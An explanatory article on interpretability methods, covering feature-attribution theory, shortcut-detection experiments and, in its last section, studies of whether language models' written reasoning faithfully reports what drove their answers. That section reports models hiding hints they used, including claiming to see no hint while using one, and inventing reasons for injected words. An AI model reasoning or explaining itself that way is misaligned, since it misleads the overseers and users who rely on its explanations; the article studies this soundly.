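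For a linear model, the sum reduces to weight × (value − average value), according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). American lenders may use the same subtraction, apart from the sign and the choice of comparison group, to find the reasons for a refusal.

### Equal scores for AND and OR

Two very small models show what information such scores can omit. Each has two inputs that are either on (1) or off (0). AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are on, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. Both models output 1 in the case to explain, where both inputs are on, and 0 in the baseline, where both are off.

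SHAP averages each input's effect on the output over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. In the AND model, the first input added changes nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. In the OR model, the first input raises the output to 1 and the second changes nothing. Each input comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets a score of 0.5 in both models.

A counterfactual test distinguishes the models. Switching one input off while the other stays on lowers AND's output to 0 but leaves OR's at 1.

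The two gradient methods need smooth functions, so AND becomes x₁x₂ and OR becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which give the right outputs at 0 and 1. For LIME, suppose that each input that is off multiplies a variant's weight by 1/4.

| Method | Score of each input in AND | Score of each input in OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
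| Actual drop in output when one input goes off | 1 | 0 |

The gradient matches the counterfactual test here, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why OR's output is 1 and not 0, because it gives both inputs a score of zero even though the output would be 0 without them. LIME's scores depend on how the four variants are weighted. If all four counted equally, LIME would also give every input 0.5.

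So 0.5 is a reasonable answer to the question of how to divide the difference between this output and the baseline output among the inputs. It does not show what would happen if one input changed, which is often what a doctor or a refused applicant wants to know.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects a whole class of methods. The class consists of methods with two properties, which both Integrated Gradients and SHAP have:

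- Completeness: the scores add up to the output for x minus the output for the baseline (or minus the average output, if the baseline is a set of inputs).
- Linearity: in the form the proof needs, if a model just adds up separate effects of separate inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

Both sound desirable, since a credit scorecard has them too. To see how they cause trouble, take three curves for the effect of an input x₁. All three are 0 at the baseline, x₁ = 0, and 1 at the value to explain, x₁ = 1:

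- The first curve rises in a straight line.
- The second reaches 1 halfway along and then stays flat.
- The third climbs to 2 halfway along and then comes back down to 1.

A network with two neurons can compute any of the three curves. Adding the same function of the remaining inputs to each curve gives three models. Linearity makes the score of x₁ depend only on its curve, and completeness makes that score 1 − 0 = 1. The other inputs also get the same scores in all three models. Yet a small increase in x₁ would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's.

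Suppose an analyst uses some rule to decide from the scores whether the output responds to small changes in x₁. The straight line and the flat curve have identical scores, so the analyst must answer "responds" with the same probability, q, for both. The analyst is right about the straight line with probability q and about the flat curve with probability 1 − q.

The theorem measures a rule by its worst cases. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose output does respond, and specificity is the lowest among all models whose output does not. The two curves limit these to q and 1 − q, so

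specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The scores are no better than random guessing in the sense that an analyst who ignored them and answered "responds" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is exactly on this limit.

The general proof follows the same plan. It fixes the model's behaviour near x in whatever way the question requires, then changes the model elsewhere until the comparison with the baseline produces the same scores. This works for any class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, including neural networks. The result covers the search for spurious features and algorithmic recourse, which means working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

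This is a worst case, and for many networks the scores may well point in the right direction. But an analyst who has only the scores can't tell whether a given network is one of them. The flat curve is also not unusual, since it is ordinary saturation.

### Tests on trained networks

Ordinary training might rarely produce the awkward models constructed in the proof. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict how the networks would respond to changes in the input, and compared the predictions with the actual responses.

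Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did no better than chance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME beat chance in some of the tests. These three are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, and they draw mainly on the network's behaviour close to the input. This should help with questions about small changes, as it does for AND and OR. It does not help with large changes, because the slope at one point is a poor guide to the output further away.

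### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend the simpler approach of defining the question precisely, then running the network on many changed inputs. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the output changes noticeably anywhere as one input varies over a range of width δ. The developer tries n random values from the range and answers "yes" if any of them changes the output noticeably. A "yes" is never wrong, so specificity is 1.

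A "no" can be wrong, if the output responds only in a part of the range that the random values missed. That part cannot be arbitrarily narrow if the network has a maximum steepness. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of input, and suppose that at some point the output passes the threshold for a noticeable change by ε. It then stays past the threshold for a distance of ε/L on either side. This stretch has a width of 2ε/L, so each try lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and

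sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, and five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. If the network could be ten times as steep (L = 10), reaching a sensitivity of 90% would take 57 tries. Developers seldom know L for a real network, so they can rarely calculate how many tries are enough.

The number of queries needed rises quickly when several inputs may vary together. With p inputs, the stretch becomes a p-dimensional cube and the chance of hitting it falls to (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. For ten inputs and the same numbers, that is about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say this example needs about 20,000 queries. By their formula, that many would give a sensitivity of 88%, and 90% would take about 22,000. With twenty inputs, 90% would take more than 200 million. These figures assume that the whole cube lies inside the range. If it were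 centred on a corner of a ten-dimensional range, the chance of hitting it would be 1,024 times smaller.

Testing ten inputs one at a time would take only about 50 queries, but it would miss joint effects. When both inputs to an OR function are on, switching off either one alone doesn't change the output. Searching all combinations of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image is impossible. Direct queries work well when a developer already has a few input factors in mind, but finding candidate factors is a separate problem.

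### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores depend on the baseline as much as on the network. If the baseline for AND and OR has only the first input off, that input gets a score of 1 in AND and 0 in OR, as in the counterfactual test. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* defends explicit baselines because choosing one makes clear which comparison the user wants.

An X-ray has no obvious neutral version to serve as a baseline. Developers often use an all-black image, but in Integrated Gradients any pixel that equals its baseline value has xᵢ − bᵢ = 0, so it gets a score of zero regardless of how the network uses it. On the colour-inverted emergency films from Mount Sinai, a metal token that is normally white would appear black and get a score of zero, even if the output depended on it entirely.

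*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters, using 500 photographs and the image network ResNet18. Its quality score is higher when removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the output quickly and restoring them raises it quickly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

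Such a benchmark can't determine which baseline is best, because it removes pixels by replacing them with other values, and those values are themselves a baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that even for a linear model, changing the replacement from zeros to random noise changes which attribution methods rank highest.

The effect also varies between networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a variant of Integrated Gradients on two image networks. Replacing the black baseline with another uniform colour usually made little difference, but replacing it with one kind of random noise cut the overlap between the heatmap and the object by three quarters in one network and left it almost unchanged in the other.

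A common remedy, called Expected Gradients, is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from real data. *FRInGe* (2026) reports that this makes the scores more stable and less dependent on any single baseline. Someone still has to choose the data, and that choice affects what the scores mean. For example, a patient could be compared with healthy people or with everyone in the emergency department.

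SHAP users must also choose what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose a network uses only a hospital tag, and in the data the tag and cloudy lungs always occur together, on half the films. The network outputs 1 for a film with both, and its average output is 0.5. The "interventional" version of SHAP fills in an absent input at random, ignoring the other inputs, and gives the tag 0.5 and the lungs 0. The "conditional" version uses only values that fit with the inputs still present. Since cloudy lungs imply a tag, it gives each 0.25, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the network uses the lungs.

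Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, trace many such disagreements to the ambiguity of the word "importance". A score of zero may mean that the network does not use an input, or that the input carries no information beyond what the others provide. The first meaning is the useful one for finding shortcuts, which favours the interventional version.

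### Side effects of removing an input

In the same example, however, the interventional version runs the network on films with a tag and clear lungs, which never occurred in training. LIME has a similar problem when it covers patches of an image. The output may then reflect how unusual the altered image is more than the loss of the covered part.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Researchers call this effect missingness bias. An attribution method that relied on this output would credit the irrelevant parts with the diagnosis. To measure the bias across a dataset, researchers black out random patches and compare how often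 the network predicts each class before and after.

Earlier remedies included retraining the network on masked images or filling the gaps with realistic content. Sridhar and colleagues propose leaving the network unchanged and adding a small linear correction to its outputs, which takes much less computation. The correction is fitted so that the answer for a masked image matches the answer for the intact one. On medical images, text and tables, this consistently reduced the bias, and it often did as well as the earlier remedies or better.

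The corrected scores warrant caution because they describe the network plus the correction, while doctors use the network without it. The correction is also fitted to recover the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour and the output should change. A correction that lowers the measured bias could therefore also remove some of the real effect.

### A dispute over SHAP

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a different objection to SHAP in *Explainability is Not a Game*, a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM. They object to the exact scores, so a better approximation would not resolve their objection.

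They imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students it predicts 7 if they study arts and come from an urban home, 4 if they study arts and do not, and 0 otherwise. Now consider an honours student from an urban home who studies science. Her honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, and changing her home or subject would make no difference. Her SHAP scores are:

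| Input | SHAP score |
|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 |
| Urban home | 0.083 |
| Studies science | −0.5 |

The honours score is zero because it is a weighted average of effects that cancel exactly. For example, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known about her, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if her subject is already known. Changing the 7 to 3 and the 4 to 2 would raise the honours score to 0.28, the largest of the three scores, although the changed numbers concern only students who are not in the honours programme.

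It is unclear how common this is. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every true-or-false function of four inputs. None showed the complete reversal in which only the relevant inputs get a zero, but more than 99% had at least one of the milder faults they looked for.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the reply that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things, arguing that the scores would mislead decision-makers whatever they meant. It also cites an earlier claim that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero.

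Much of this disagreement is about what "influence" means. An urban home does influence the model's predictions for arts students outside the honours programme, so a non-zero score doesn't break the rule that an input which never matters gets a zero. The scores compare this student with the average over all kinds of student. That comparison is mathematically sound, but few people looking up the reasons for one student's prediction would guess that the scores depend so heavily on other students. The critics are right about how readers are likely to understand the scores.

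The critics keep Shapley's rule but change how a set of inputs is valued (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025, *The Explanation Game*). *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) bases the new value on logic. If a set is worth 1 when fixing its members guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, the honours student's status scores 1 and the other two inputs score 0. But for AND and OR with both inputs on, this definition again gives every input 0.5, so it does not remove the ambiguity behind the theorem.

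Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, defends its use in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He argues that a method can be useful on balance even if it sometimes misleads. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model. He concedes that this evidence is anecdotal and that measuring the overall benefit would require a representative sample of real uses.

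Molnar's mathematical point is stronger. If an analyst calculates SHAP scores for many inputs and plots them against the values of one feature, the plot reproduces the slope of a linear model, or the curve of a model that adds up separate effects. The three curves used to illustrate the theorem would look quite different from one another in such a plot. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the scores for a single input and the plot combines scores from many. Molnar acknowledges that interactions make these plots harder to interpret, and interactions are common in neural networks.

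### What the theorem leaves possible

If a developer knows that a model is linear, they can work out its weights from its SHAP scores, because the flat and falling curves are ruled out. The gradient also correctly gives the effect of a very small change. The theorem does not apply to methods that give up completeness or linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes a method that was designed to have neither property for this reason. Such methods can still be inaccurate, so they need to be tested against known answers.

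Even scores that describe a network perfectly have another limit. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when two inputs are strongly correlated, no method can produce a ranking that is true to each trained model, stays the same after retraining and never declares a tie. In their example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, and retraining it with a different random seed can change which of the two comes first, and with it the main reason in a refusal letter. They found such unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

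Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models cuts the rate of such reversals to below 1%, but it leaves some inputs tied. The average describes what models trained this way tend to use, while the lender's refusals come from one model.

A developer can still use a heatmap to choose what to test, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on the horse photographs. This works only if the heatmap highlights the right part of the input. Researchers have studied how often that happens by giving heatmaps to users and by checking whether the heatmaps change when a network's weights are randomised.

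## Experiments on whether explanations reveal an unknown dependence

Accounts of heatmaps exposing a shortcut come from cases where the method worked, so they don't show how often a developer who suspects nothing would notice one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts in training data. Because the researchers knew which feature each model depended on, they could check whether its explanations revealed that feature.

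### Planting a shortcut

The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding a pair of vertical stripes, or blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, that class was children before puberty.

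They then checked that a model had learned the shortcut. They took images without the planted feature that the model assigned to some other class, added the feature and ran the model again:

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the altered class

A model counted as spurious if its score for a planted feature was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all three features were below 0.1 in every class. This score is a counterfactual test, so it establishes the dependence without any explanation method.

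The study covered three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution:** the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive contributions as the calculation runs back through the layers.
- **Concept scores:** a method called TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images.
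- **Influential examples:** influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the model's error for a given image.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity with an index called SSIM, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Detection of a known signal:** how closely the spurious model's heatmap for an image with the planted feature matches an ideal heatmap that marks only that feature.
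- **Cause for concern:** how similar the two models' heatmaps are for images without the feature. A high value is bad, because somebody who sees only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' heatmaps are for images with the feature. A high value is again bad, because the heatmap would cast suspicion on a model that ignores the feature. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal one.

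### Tags, stripes and blur

For the tag, the most informative comparison is between the detection measure and the variant of the false alarm measure, because both use the same ideal heatmap. In each cell below, the first number is for models that relied on the tag and the second is for models that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
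| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it. With dogs, the gradient heatmaps of the normal models were even closer to the ideal. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag.

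Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for stripes. For blur, detection fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the heatmaps largely missed a dependence that the spurious score had confirmed. (Another table in the paper's appendix, with abbreviations that the paper does not define, seems to give much higher values for blur on hand X-rays, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain.)

On images without the tag, the similarity between the two models' heatmaps was 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. The researchers conclude that such heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity by their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. The difference may be due to training the models separately, as the researchers report no comparison between two normal models. A developer with only one model would also have nothing to compare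 it with.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarms. But scores for ordinary concepts alone, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between the spurious and the normal models. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top for a spurious model, provided the researchers started from a tagged image. A common quality check for such rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the right class, improved in spurious models, so it could make a faulty model look more trustworthy.

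### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models with the help of explanations. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper marks a result as statistically significant:

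| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Uninformed participants rated it 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, so the explanations only made them more doubtful. Influential examples lowered their rating of the normal model by the same amount.

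The ratings are noisy. Informed participants who saw no explanation preferred the spurious model to the normal one, which makes little sense. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning. The study is reasonable evidence that these explanations do not make a shortcut obvious, but weaker evidence about what specialists would notice.

### A dispute over the measures

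Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the three measures can't distinguish a good explanation from a useless one. They built an ideal heatmap method, which marks a planted stripe when the model relies on it, and a random method, which produces noise. The ideal method scored 1.000 for detection and 0.990 for false alarms, while the random method scored 0.965 and 0.996.

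This objection is serious, but it may apply less strongly to the X-ray results. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity of less than 0.00023 between two random images, so the two teams probably calculated or scaled SSIM differently.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a different measure, the Explainer Divergence Score. It is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell from one explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. A score of 0.5 means the explanation contains no usable information. For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

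All the methods tested in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* scored above 0.5. Integrated Gradients scored from 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and from 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional scenes. On those scenes, the paper reports at least 98% accuracy even for images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to classes the feature had never marked. The researchers saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

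Both teams can therefore be right, because heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people can't see. But the classifier needed explanations from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal, all with the same planted feature. A developer who has one model and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such collection. The classifier may also respond to any lasting difference between models trained on altered and unaltered images, even one unrelated to the shortcut. Concept scores, for instance, differed slightly even on unrelated images, and Cardozo and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

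### Explanations of untrained networks

An older test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and another group of colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and recalculated its heatmaps. A heatmap that barely changes can't reflect what the network learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that some heatmaps still looked plausible with the random weights.

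Methods that keep only positive contributions, such as Guided Backprop, are largely insensitive to the weights in the higher layers. This fits Guided Backprop's results in the planted-tag experiment, where it had the highest detection scores but also highlighted the tag most when the model did not use it. It seems to highlight whatever is conspicuous in the image.

The title of the 2025 paper refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The software had tested a great many spots separately, and some passed by chance.

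*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found internal values that correlated with whether the review was positive, though the network had learned nothing. A standard correction for multiple tests removes this kind of error. It does not help when a result is much better than guessing but no better than an untrained network would give. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

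p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers applied this test to probes, simple models that try to read a property from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT recognised positive reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Even a random network gives each word its own set of numbers, so a probe can still learn which words are in the sentence. Some probes did pass the test. When probes estimated the location of places from their names, those on the last layers of a trained model did clearly better than those on the random copies.

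More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer and what form it may take, then report its error and uncertainty. They would also check whether other explanations fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly. A researcher can rule out the B-only explanation by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The output then becomes 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0.

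Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would prevent some false discoveries but does little to reveal shortcuts. An X-ray model that relies on a tag and one that relies on the lungs both differ from an untrained network. Telling them apart requires a model trained without the shortcut, which a developer can build deliberately only if they already know about the shortcut. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false discoveries "a low bar", and its framework does not cover exploratory work that aims only to generate hypotheses.

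### Searching many heatmaps at once

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the aeroplane padding with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, using five image datasets. Four of these had only 1,000 images each and came in two versions with different imbalances. A group of exceptions to the shortcut could make up as little as 1% of the images.

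SpRAy worked reliably only on artificial images of squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In a set of portraits where the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark, only 6 of the 30 images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. In another set, where the shortcut for blond hair was gender, it found no usable grouping by gender and often sorted the portraits by background colour. It also sorted tissue slides by a black bar covering part of some images. The researchers think these were accidental correlations in their samples, but they did not test whether the models used them. SpRAy may have revealed unplanned shortcuts while missing the ones the researchers were looking for.

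Even in the successful cases, the researchers had to draw the boundaries between groups by eye after trying many settings, because automatic grouping almost never gave usable results. They doubt that someone who did not know what the shortcut was could have done the same.

Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of correcting a model that has learned a shortcut. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, then averaged the results. The table gives the mean of these averages over all nine dataset versions. Methods that need group labels received correct ones.

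| Method | How it corrects the model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut from the network's internal values | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for responding to the shortcut | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that a teacher has checked | 84.1% |

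The first four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Their results were usually worse when the labels came from SpRAy. On images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. For four of the nine versions, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

CFKD needs no such labels. It changes each image until the model's answer flips, and a teacher decides whether the right answer has changed too. In one example, the model switched from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the watermark became more opaque, although the mouth stayed the same. A person could notice this without having suspected the watermark, so the method is promising for discovering such dependences as well as correcting them. But the comparison probably overstates how well it works, because the teacher was a second network that the researchers had trained on balanced data, which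 a developer with a biased dataset would not have. A human teacher would have had to check about 4,000 altered images for each dataset of 1,000.

### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

Adebayo and colleagues advise developers who want to confirm a suspected shortcut to start from images that contain it and request the heatmap for the class linked to it. TCAV also needs examples of the suspected feature. A developer who knows this much can often skip the explanation, add the feature to other images and count how many outputs change. A conspicuous tag that the model ignores would not raise this measure, called the spurious score. Explanations are more useful for confirmation when a feature is hard to add or remove, since TCAV requires only example images, but TCAV's failure with blur shows that it can miss such features too.

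To discover an unsuspected shortcut, a developer must happen to inspect an image that contains it, and the explanation must mark it in a way that looks wrong. If 1 film in 100 carries a hospital tag, a developer who views 50 random heatmaps has a 60% chance of seeing no tagged film. Software that proposes concepts automatically does not remove the problem. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

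## What a language model says about its own reasons

Developers can ask a language model, a network trained to continue text, why it gave an answer, but the model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is faithful. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output. It could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test for, and asking for one seems easier than inferring a dependence from heatmaps and tests, as developers of X-ray classifiers have to do.

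### Why the reply is another output

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in all the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan, and the lender asks why. The question becomes more text for the model to continue, and the model calculates its reply the same way it calculated the recommendation. It never looks up which parts of the application affected the recommendation.

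Training does little to make the reply accurate. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and people usually explain loan refusals by debts and income. Developers then train it to produce replies that get high ratings, but the raters don't know what drove the recommendation. If the applicant's apparent nationality had tipped the decision, the most likely reply might still be about debts. A different model that read the same application and recommendation could probably write an equally convincing explanation, although it had no part in the decision. The same doubt applies when a model describes its own values.

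Accurate self-reports are possible in principle because the network, while writing the reply, can use internal values it calculated for the earlier text, including some that affected the recommendation.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Because it comes first, it can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes the two steps in this way:

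reasoning c: drawn from p(c | prompt)

answer a: drawn from p(a | prompt, c)

The second line contains the prompt as well as the reasoning. A name in a loan application can therefore change the answer by changing the reasoning, or change it directly and leave no trace in the written reasoning.

### The hint test

Nobody can recognise a faithful explanation just by reading it. Researchers therefore add a factor whose effect they can measure, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual procedure has four steps:

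1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning on those questions mentions the hint.

The first three steps are a counterfactual test, which establishes that the hint matters. Only the last one concerns the explanation.

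In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to an option it did not choose the first time. With the hint, the model switches to the hinted option on 240 questions and to one of the other two options on 80. Its reasoning mentions the hint on 60 of the 240, so the raw rate of mentioning the hint is 25%.

However, models answer with some randomness, which probably explains the 80 switches to options the hint did not recommend. These average 40 per option, so about 40 of the switches to the hinted option were probably also due to chance. If the model mentions the hint in none of those 40 cases, the corrected rate is 60/200, or 30%. The other 680 questions provide no evidence about faithfulness.

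The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. If the reasoning includes the professor's opinion but justifies option C on other grounds, it mentions the hint without mentioning its effect on the answer.

### Results since 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answers in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) calls this rationalisation, because the written reasoning justified answers that came from superficial cues.

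These models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two that had, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They used six kinds of hint and corrected for answers that changed by chance. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint appeared to come from unauthorised access to the answers, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1, so neither model consistently mentioned its hints more often.

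*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises this result as a rate below 20%, which is true of many individual hints but not of the averages. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases that go beyond omission, in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one.

Reasoning models appear to be better than ordinary ones at reporting what influenced their answers. James Chua and Owain Evans found a substantial improvement in three reasoning models, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that they tested only hints that appealed to the user's opinion, on one set of exam questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a divergence between the reasoning and the final answer in open-weight models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an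 influence that a developer can find in the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions what the test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, because a short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, and a hint could change the answer by leading the model to a line of argument that it then writes out in full. But for a developer trying to find out which input factors matter, an omission is as harmful as a false statement. For example, a lender who reads a sound argument about debts does not learn that nationality determined which argument the model made.

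According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank make the related criticism that such tests compare outputs with other outputs and don't examine the network's internal workings. A model that passes has been consistent on the cases tested, but it may still fail when other factors vary.

Similar failures occur without these artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. In that case, at least one of the arguments did not produce the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models, but they were not entirely faithful either.

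### Can a model report its internal states?

While the hint test compares a text with behaviour, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic compared a model's reports with an internal state he had set himself. His 2025 paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, starts from the problem that conversation alone is not enough to tell real introspection from confabulation (an invented account that sounds right).

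Lindsey recorded the network's internal values on text about a concept and subtracted the average for other concepts, leaving a pattern specific to that concept. He then added the pattern to the network's internal values while the model answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and reported the injection before the concept had appeared in its reply. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words.

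Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and less capable models did much worse, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. Lindsey also ran control trials without an injection, in which the best models almost never claimed to notice one. As a second control, he asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", to check whether the added pattern simply made the model more likely to agree with anything.

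Another of his experiments more directly addresses why a model gave an answer. He put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also injected the word's pattern into the model's internal values for the preceding text, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier internal values to some extent when answering, but its account was still untrue.

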